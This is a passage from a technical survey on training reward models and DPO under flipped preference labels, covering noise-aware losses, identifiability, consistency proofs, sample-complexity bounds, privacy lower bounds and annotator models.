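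The flips hardly affected FA-DPO. At an injected rate of 40%, its answers on HH_Golden beat those of the supervised starting model 78.6% of the time, compared with 26.9% for DPO and 54.1% for the best of the other methods. On UltraFeedback the win rates were much closer, at 69.8% for FA-DPO and 64.4% for DPO. FA-DPO also helped larger models on UltraFeedback with 40% flips, where Llama-3.1-8B reached 78.9% accuracy, compared with 65.0% under DPO, and Mistral-7B reached 78.5%, compared with 62.1%.

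These gains are large partly because, in the simulation, each comparison's features determine whether its label is flipped. A model that learns this rule can reverse the wrong labels and recover nearly all of the original data, which would explain why FA-DPO is as accurate with 40% flips as with 20%. The rule also explains why DPO's accuracy on HH_Golden falls so steeply, by roughly one percentage point for each additional point of flips, as expected if DPO learned the flips as preferences. Real flips are presumably much less predictable, so even exact flip rates wouldn't show which labels to reverse.

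The warm-up made a large difference. With 20% flips on HH_Golden, accuracy was 97–99% with it and 77–85% without it.

Only the runs without injected flips tested the method on naturally occurring errors, and these runs used all the features. On UltraFeedback, FA-DPO was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than DPO, but its win rate was no better (66.9% against 67.0%). The accuracy gain is hard to interpret because the test labels come from the same dataset and may share its errors. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, and correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

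### Weights derived from two flip rates

Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, combine the two extensions by letting both ε₀ and ε₁ depend on the comparison. They ask how to weight the ordinary DPO loss so that its best margin is the one for unflipped labels. In the notation used here, labels for the left and right responses need weights in the ratio

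p/q to (1 − p)/(1 − q).

At a margin of 4 with 10% flips in both directions, a label for the better response should count about seven times as much as a label for the worse one. The flip mixture already applies this weighting. Its gradient with respect to the margin is the ordinary Bradley–Terry gradient multiplied by the same weight and by 1 − ε₀ − ε₁, which makes comparisons with high flip rates count for less.

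Because p and q are unknown, Qu and colleagues train a small network to compute each label's weight from its reward margin and the sum of the two implicit rewards, rather than estimating the two rates. They train the network so that the language model keeps the same preferences after the prompt has been translated into Chinese and back.

The experiments injected only random, symmetric flips, so they don't test unequal rates. On a summarisation dataset with 20% flips, the average weight was 0.72 for faithful labels and 0.33 for flipped ones. On Anthropic's dialogues with 40% flips, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so the network could barely distinguish flipped labels from faithful ones.

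### Hard comparisons and careless labels

Suppose annotators compare two poems. Eighty per cent prefer the first, and every label matches the annotator's preference. They also compare 102 and 112 as answers to 17 × 6. Everyone intends to choose 102, but 20% of the labels are flipped. In both cases, 80% of the labels favour the same response, so the labels alone can't show whether annotators disagreed or made mistakes.

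The reason is a symmetry in the flip mixture. If m is the probability that an annotator intends the less popular response, the probability of a label for it is

ε + m − 2εm,

and exchanging ε and m changes nothing. If each pair has its own flip rate, any margin of at least 1.39 fits the labels of either pair. If the rate can exceed one half, any margin of −1.39 or below fits too.

The problem is worse with one label per pair. Whatever the rewards are, an unrestricted flip model can set ε to zero for labels that agree with them and to one for labels that contradict them. Any ordering of the responses then fits the data perfectly if the margins are large enough. Keeping ε below one half helps only a little, because the model can still give a contradicted label a rate close to one half. The loss on that label is then about 0.69, and the label has almost no effect on the rewards.

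Even a simple flip model can have this problem if the reward margin is one of its features. Suppose there are no flips, but the fitted margins are all twice as large as the true ones. Flip rates of 24% at a fitted margin of 1, 20% at 2, 10% at 4 and 2% at 8 would make the model's predictions exactly right. FA-DPO can come close to this pattern. With ε = σ(−0.9 − 0.3|Δ|), its predicted frequencies are within two percentage points of the true ones at every margin. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) divides the margin by a constant to simulate errors that become more common as the margin shrinks. As with Sun and colleagues' simulated annotators, the effect is indistinguishable from a change in the reward scale.

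The safest features are those that can affect slips but not the intended choice, such as randomised screen position or, if the developer assigned pairs at random, the number of comparisons since the annotator's last break. Response length is riskier because people may care about it. In the earlier example of a model that rewards length too much, correct labels for short answers only lost influence. With FA-DPO, the difference in length may predict which labels contradict the rewards. The method may then raise ε above one half for such pairs and treat correct labels for short answers as evidence that the longer answers are better.

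### Data that would separate the two

More labels from other annotators don't help distinguish the poems from the sum, because two annotators agree 68% of the time on either pair. Showing each pair to the same annotator twice does help if tastes are stable, because the two labels will then always match for the poems but differ 32% of the time for the sum.

Response times could provide separate evidence. If the flips come from quick random guesses and the other answers are slow, quick labels for the sum will split evenly and slow ones will all favour 102. For the poems, quick and slow labels will both favour the first poem 80% of the time, unless speed is related to taste. Response times wouldn't identify flips by an annotator who reads carefully and then clicks the wrong button.

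Asking annotators to explain their choices seems to be a poor way to catch flipped labels. Wu showed 50 participants a response they had rejected, presented it as their choice and asked them to justify it. They objected in only 9% of 200 trials.

Gold pairs measure slips most directly, but the developer now needs enough of them at each level of the features. Dividing the pairs into four equal groups by length, for example, doubles the standard error of each estimated rate.

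A small set of trusted labels doesn't always improve training. Qu and colleagues also trained their weighting network on 256 trusted summary comparisons instead of using translated prompts. With 20% flips, the resulting model's summaries beat those of ordinary DPO 52.8% of the time, compared with 61.6% for the version without trusted labels. With 40% flips, the win rates were 62.6% with trusted labels and 61.1% without. Qu and colleagues suggest that a set this small may not represent the full range of comparisons, even if its labels are correct.

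## Consistency and sample complexity under random flips

When the reward is linear in fixed features and the flip rate is known, theory predicts fairly well whether rewards fitted with a given loss approach the true ones as the dataset grows, and how many extra comparisons the flips require. There is much less theory for unknown flip rates, separate rates per annotator, and neural networks.

### What each loss converges to

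In the earlier example, annotators intend to choose the first response with probability p = 0.9, and a flip rate of 10% lowers its share of the recorded labels to 82%. If the pair's margin is fitted separately from unlimited labels, both the flip mixture and the unbiased flip-corrected loss converge to the true margin of 2.20, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit converges to 1.52. Label smoothing converges to 1.13 because it fits a frequency of 75.6%. Its margin cannot exceed 1.52, however strongly annotators prefer the first response.

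All four losses rank the two responses correctly. For each loss, the fitted probability rises with p and equals one half when p is one half, so the fitted margin has the same sign as the true margin.

This argument requires a separate margin for every pair, and it can fail once pairs share parameters. Suppose correctness adds 4 to an answer's reward and each worked example adds 1. Half of the training pairs differ only in correctness, and the other half differ only by one worked example. With 10% flips, an ordinary fit estimates these values as 2.05 and 0.78. Between a correct answer without examples and an incorrect answer with three, the true margin is 4 − 3 = 1 in favour of the correct answer, but the fitted margin is about −0.3, so the reward model scores the incorrect one higher. Label smoothing lowers the fitted margin slightly further, to −0.4. The flip mixture and the unbiased loss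 recover the values 4 and 1 and rank the two answers correctly.

The ordinary fit gets the new comparison wrong because flips compress the large value more than the small one, and the comparison weighs one large value against several small ones. Mixed pairs in the training data would reduce the error. In Luo and colleagues' simulations with Gaussian features, flips left the direction of the weights unbiased, so the fit preserved the order. Real features are not Gaussian, and a developer has no general guarantee that an ordinary fit will preserve the order.

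### Why a biased loss can give a consistent estimate

An estimator is consistent if it converges to the true value as the amount of data grows. The flip mixture is consistent when the flip rate is known, despite the bias that Chowdhury and colleagues object to.

The proof is short. Let q* be the true frequency with which recorded labels favour the first response, and let q = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ) be the model's prediction. The average flip-mixture loss per label is

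−q* log q − (1 − q*) log(1 − q).

Its derivative with respect to q is (q − q*)/[q(1 − q)], which is negative below q* and positive above it, so the only minimum is at q = q*. Since q rises strictly with Δ for any ε below one half, only the true margin gives q = q*.

If the reward model has shared parameters but can represent the true rewards, those rewards minimise the expected loss on every pair at once. Any other minimiser gives the same margins on every pair the data cover. By the standard argument for maximum likelihood, the estimated margins on those pairs then converge to the true ones as the sample grows, as long as the parameters stay within fixed bounds.

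In the example with p = 0.9, the average flip-mixture loss at the true margin is 0.471, while the ordinary loss on unflipped labels averages 0.325. This difference is the bias that Chowdhury and colleagues point out. But both losses are lowest at a margin of 2.20, and training uses only the location of that minimum.

The unbiased loss has an advantage when the reward model cannot represent the true rewards. Suppose annotators' taste for longer answers levels off, so that a one-unit difference in length has a true margin of 1 and a four-unit difference has a margin of only 2. A reward that is linear in length cannot match both. With equal numbers of the two kinds of pair and no flips, an ordinary fit gives a weight of 0.56 per unit. With 10% flips, the unbiased loss still gives 0.56, because its average over the flips equals the ordinary loss on clean labels for every value of the weight.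 The flip mixture gives 0.60, because the pairs with the wider margin have less influence on its fit. Neither weight is correct, and the difference is small here, but a developer who wants the same compromise that clean labels would give has a reason to prefer the unbiased loss.

### The information in each label

Fisher information measures how precisely labels determine a parameter. With n labels on pairs of the same margin, the standard error of the estimated margin is about 1/√(n × information). The information in one label is the average square of its pull on the margin. Let q′ = (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ)σ(−Δ) be the slope of q. A label for the first response has probability q and pull q′/q, and a label for the second has probability 1 − q and pull −q′/(1 − q). The average square is therefore q′²/q + q′²/(1 − q), or

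(1 − 2ε)²[σ(Δ)σ(−Δ)]² / (q(1 − q)).

Without flips, this reduces to σ(Δ)σ(−Δ). The table gives the share of that information which survives the flips.

| Flip rate | Margin 0 | Margin 1 | Margin 2 | Margin 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 95% | 91% | 63% |
| 5% | 81% | 77% | 64% | 23% |
| 10% | 64% | 58% | 43% | 11% |
| 20% | 36% | 31% | 19% | 4% |
| 30% | 16% | 13% | 7% | 1% |
| 40% | 4% | 3% | 2% | 0.3% |

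Flips remove a much larger share of the information from easy pairs than from close ones. At a margin of 4, even a 1% flip rate removes more than a third of it. Estimating that margin with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 230 labels without flips and about 2,000 with a 10% flip rate. This is because the size of a large margin can be estimated only from how rarely the worse response wins, and flips add many such wins.

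With a known flip rate and a fixed number of parameters, the flip mixture uses all of this information in large samples. The unbiased loss is also consistent, but it can waste much of the information when pairs share parameters. The next table is for a reward with a single weight and a flip rate of 10%, where half of the pairs have the first margin and half have the second. Each entry is the number of labels a loss needs for every label an ordinary fit would need without flips.

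| Margins in the data | Flip mixture | Unbiased loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 1 and 4 | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| 1 and 8 | 1.9 | 43 |

At a margin of 8, nearly all the variation in the recorded labels comes from flips. The unbiased loss still gives these pairs eight times the leverage of the hard ones, so their noise dominates the estimate. The flip mixture gives the wide-margin pairs almost no weight. The two losses were much closer in Luo and colleagues' simulations, presumably because few margins were that wide.

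### The guarantee for rDPO

Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound on the error of rDPO for a finite number of comparisons. Their clearest result is for a log-linear policy, a language model whose log-probability for a response is a weighted sum of d fixed features, up to a constant for each prompt. One can obtain such features by freezing a network and training only its last layer. The theorem assumes that

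- the intended labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, with rewards that the policy class can represent;
- each label flips independently with a known probability ε below one half;
- the features and weights are bounded, so no margin exceeds some limit M.

With n comparisons, the typical error in the fitted margins of the training pairs is then at most of order

(1/(1 − 2ε)) × √(d/n),

multiplied by 1/[σ(M)σ(−M)]. The proof has three steps.

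1. Consider the gradient of the loss at the true weights, before division by 1 − 2ε. Each comparison contributes its feature difference times q minus the recorded label, coded as 1 or 0. This residual averages zero and never exceeds 1 in size, so the contributions largely cancel and leave a random gradient of order √(d/n).
2. The curvature of this loss does not depend on the labels. For each comparison it is 1 − 2ε times the curvature of the ordinary loss, which is at least proportional to σ(M)σ(−M).
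3. The fitted weights minimise the loss, so their distance from the true weights is at most about the random gradient divided by the curvature.

Flips therefore do their damage by flattening the loss, while the random gradient stays about as large as before.

Keeping the bound unchanged requires 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons. This factor is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 at 20%, 6.3 at 30% and 25 at 40%. By this measure, the 10,000 film-review comparisons with 40% flips were equivalent to about 400 clean ones.

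These factors compare two upper bounds. For near ties they match the loss of Fisher information exactly, but they can greatly underestimate the extra labels needed when a dataset has wide margins. In the example with margins of 1 and 8, the unbiased loss needed 43 times as many labels, while the factor was only 1.6. This is consistent with the theorem because the bound for clean data is already very loose: it includes the factor 1/[σ(M)σ(−M)], which is about 57 for M = 4 and 3,000 for M = 8.

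A second theorem uses the error in the weights to bound the lost reward. It requires the starting model to produce responses that vary in every direction of feature space. If the model almost always gives short answers, comparisons between its responses contain little evidence about long ones, and a policy that moves towards long answers may do badly. Chowdhury and colleagues measure this problem with a ratio κ that compares the variance of the features under the policies in question with their variance under the starting model. The bound grows with √κ, so it is ten times as large when κ is 100 as when κ is 1.

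The second theorem gives a rate of 1/√n only if the feature differences in the sample span the whole feature space. Otherwise its bound includes a term of order (d/n)^(1/4), and halving that term takes 16 times as many comparisons, compared with four times as many for a 1/√n term. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) removes the slower term, up to logarithmic factors, by using a smaller regularisation constant in the proof, and leaves rDPO itself unchanged. Under Chowdhury and colleagues' coverage assumption, the sample spans the feature space once it is large enough, so the improvement matters mostly for smaller datasets and for features that rarely vary.

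Zhou and colleagues treat explicit reward models in the same way. For both a linear reward and a log-linear DPO policy, the intended labels follow a logistic regression on feature differences, and only the meaning of the weights changes. Flips have the same effect in both cases, but the coverage requirements differ. With an explicit reward model, one can choose the policy that does best under the least favourable rewards compatible with the data. The bound then requires the data to cover only the features that a single good policy would use. Standard DPO does not choose its policy this way and needs coverage for every policy in its class.

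The guarantees also depend on the flips being random. If an adversary inspects the data and chooses a fraction α of the labels to change, Zhou and colleagues' bound gains a term of order √α that no amount of data removes. The term falls to order α if the data cover every direction well. Changes made after deliberate privacy flips count 1/(1 − 2ε) times as much in the bound as changes made before them, because correcting for the flips magnifies the later changes. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) bounds the effect of any K reversals among N comparisons without using a flip probability. The bounds depend on K/N and on how much the responses' features differ. One of the paper's defences removes the K pairs with the largest feature differences, which introduces some bias even if nobody has tampered with the labels.

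### Lower bounds

Could a cleverer method avoid the factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)²? Research on privacy suggests that it could not, at least in the worst case. In randomized response, each label flips with a known probability, so limits on learning from private labels also apply to learning from flipped ones. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, prove that every method has, for some true rewards, an average squared error of at least order

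d/n + d/[(e^a − 1)²n],

where a is the privacy level. Since e^a = (1 − ε)/ε, this is

(d/n) × [1 + ε²/(1 − 2ε)²].

The squared upper bound for the unbiased loss has 1/(1 − 2ε)² in place of the expression in square brackets. The two expressions differ by at most a factor of five, at a flip rate of 40%. As ε approaches one half, the required sample size therefore grows at the same rate under both, apart from constants and the factor that depends on M.

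The proof constructs many weight vectors that lie close together and shows that the private labels contain too little information to tell them apart. The proof covers any way of privatising the labels, so replacing flips with a different kind of noise would not help. If annotators trust the developer with their true labels, the developer can add noise once to the training objective, and the extra error from privacy then falls in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n.

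The same paper gives a finite-sample bound for the flip mixture, but only for low flip rates. Chowdhury and colleagues need the loss to be convex for every possible label, and they state the condition as a > M. At a flip rate of 10%, a is 2.2, so every margin would have to be below 2.2. Even this condition seems too weak, because at this flip rate the loss is already concave when the margin contradicts the label by more than 1.1.

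The 2023 paper concludes that the flip mixture is ill-suited to a tight estimate and proposes the unbiased loss instead. This is too strong, because the restriction comes from the method of proof. The flip mixture is consistent at any known flip rate below one half, and in large samples it is at least as precise as the unbiased loss when the model is correct. But nobody has shown that training will find the right minimum when the loss is not convex, a problem the unbiased loss avoids for linear rewards.

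The 2023 paper also covers a procedure for the unbiased loss that needs less computation. It makes one pass through the comparisons, updating the weights after each one. With good coverage, the error is still of order 1/[(1 − 2ε)√n], apart from a very slowly growing factor, so a developer doesn't have to find the exact minimum to benefit from the correction.

### Unknown flip rates

All these theorems assume a known flip rate, so they do not cover a rate chosen by cross-validation.

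If the developer estimates the flip rate from gold questions, any error in the estimate passes into the rewards and does not shrink as ordinary comparisons accumulate. The number of gold questions has to grow in proportion to n, the number of ordinary comparisons, for the error in the rewards to keep falling in proportion to 1/√n.

Learning ε jointly with the rewards avoids this limit if the comparisons identify ε. The general theory of maximum likelihood then gives consistency and the usual convergence rate, but the estimate of the reward scale becomes less precise, because a higher flip rate has much the same effect on the labels as a smaller scale. For a flip rate of 10% and a reward with a single weight, the next table shows how many times more labels the flip mixture needs when ε is also estimated. The last column gives the standard error of the estimated flip rate.

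| Margins in the data | Extra factor for an unknown rate | Standard error of ε with 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 26 | 3.4 points |
| 1 and 4 | 2.1 | 0.6 points |
| 1 and 8 | 1.1 | 0.4 points |

A rough prior estimate of ε therefore helps a lot when most pairs are close, but adds almost nothing when the data contain many very easy pairs. With many very easy pairs, the flip mixture needs only about a twentieth as many labels as the unbiased loss, even though the mixture has to estimate the flip rate and the unbiased loss is given it. This calculation assumes the logistic curve is exactly right at large margins.

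The usual theory does not hold when no labels are flipped, because the true value of ε is then at the edge of its range. An unrestricted estimate would fall below zero about half the time, and requiring ε ≥ 0 sets those estimates to zero. With 1,000 unflipped labels, half at a margin of 1 and half at a margin of 4, the remaining estimates would average roughly 0.9%, with the reward scale pushed upwards to match. An interval of plus or minus two standard errors around the estimate is unreliable here. A likelihood-ratio test for flips also needs a threshold of 2.71 instead of 3.84 at the 5% level, because only positive values of ε count as evidence.

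The normal approximation can also require a very large dataset. Without flips, only about one label in 3,000 contradicts a margin of 8, so a dataset with a few thousand such pairs may contain no contradictions or several. The estimate of ε depends heavily on these few labels, and its distribution is far from normal until the dataset contains many contradictions.

### Guarantees for annotator models

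If each annotator has a separate flip rate, the number of rates to estimate usually grows with the dataset, because new comparisons bring new annotators. With 20 labels per annotator, the individual rates never become precise, however many comparisons are collected. Errors in these rates can also distort the estimated rewards, which is known in statistics as the incidental parameters problem.

If each annotator gives only one label, the model is the same as one with an unrestricted flip rate for each comparison. Any ordering of the responses then fits the labels perfectly, so more data do not help. It is safer to treat the annotators' rates as draws from a distribution with two or three unknown parameters and to average the likelihood over that distribution. The number of unknowns then stays fixed as annotators join, and the ordinary theory applies if the assumed distribution is right.

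Shejole and colleagues note that Crowd-BT came without theoretical guarantees. The available results concern trust-scaled models. According to Shejole and colleagues, *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, by Jin and colleagues, proves convergence for a method that alternates gradient steps between the scores and the reliabilities.

In their own analysis, they arrange the products of reliabilities and rewards in a matrix, with a row for each annotator and a column for each item. Each comparison gives noisy evidence about the difference between two entries in the same row. The matrix has rank one, meaning all its rows are multiples of a single row, so it has far fewer unknowns than entries.

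Shejole and colleagues assume that the annotator and the two items in each comparison are independent, uniform random draws. With enough comparisons, the resulting measurements approximately preserve the size of the relevant low-rank matrices, a condition called restricted isometry. As a result, every local minimum of the optimization problem solved in each round of their expectation–maximization procedure is nearly as good as the global minimum.

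The guarantee for the whole procedure is weaker. The likelihood rises each round and the estimates approach a stationary point, but that point may not be the best fit or match the true rewards. Reward-model datasets also violate the sampling assumption, because each response is usually compared only with the other response to the same prompt. Neither result applies directly to separate flip rates.

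### What reaches neural reward models

Chowdhury and colleagues' first theorem also covers neural policies, but the bound then has an extra term that depends on how sharply the network's output curves as its weights change. This term is zero for a log-linear policy, but for a neural network it stays positive however many comparisons the developer collects, so the theorem does not establish that the error vanishes.

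Even where the theory applies, the bounds are too loose for planning a dataset. For a frozen network with 4,096 features, a margin limit of 4 and a flip rate of 10%, the upper bound guarantees a typical margin error of 1 only after about 20 million comparisons, assuming the unspecified constant is 1. An estimate based on Fisher information is about 36,000 if every margin is 1. The theorems are more useful for showing how the required number of comparisons grows with the flip rate than for estimating the number itself.

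The result that comes closest to neural networks requires a different loss. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SquareχPO*, replace the logarithmic loss with a squared error on probabilities. If z is +1 for a label that favours the first response and −1 otherwise, the loss is

[2σ(Δ) − 1 − z/(1 − 2ε)]².

The average of z is (1 − 2ε)(2p − 1), so with unrestricted margins the expected loss is lowest at the correct value, σ(Δ) = p. Unlike the unbiased loss, this loss has an upper limit, about 5 for a flip rate of 10%. Its gradient also shrinks toward zero when the rewards strongly contradict a label, as it does under the flip mixture.

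With this loss, Zhou and colleagues report an error of order 1/√n under random flips at a known rate, for general classes of policy, including nonlinear ones. They also change DPO's implicit reward by adding the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's to the logarithm of that ratio, which discourages the policy from moving to responses that the reference model rarely gives. The guarantee therefore covers only the loss and the changed reward used together, not rDPO or a neural reward model trained with the flip mixture.

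The guarantee also applies only to the exact minimiser of the loss, which training a neural network may not find. Such guarantees weaken as the policy class becomes more flexible, and large networks often have far more parameters than a preference dataset has labels. A network that large can memorise the flipped labels, and none of these theorems rules that out.
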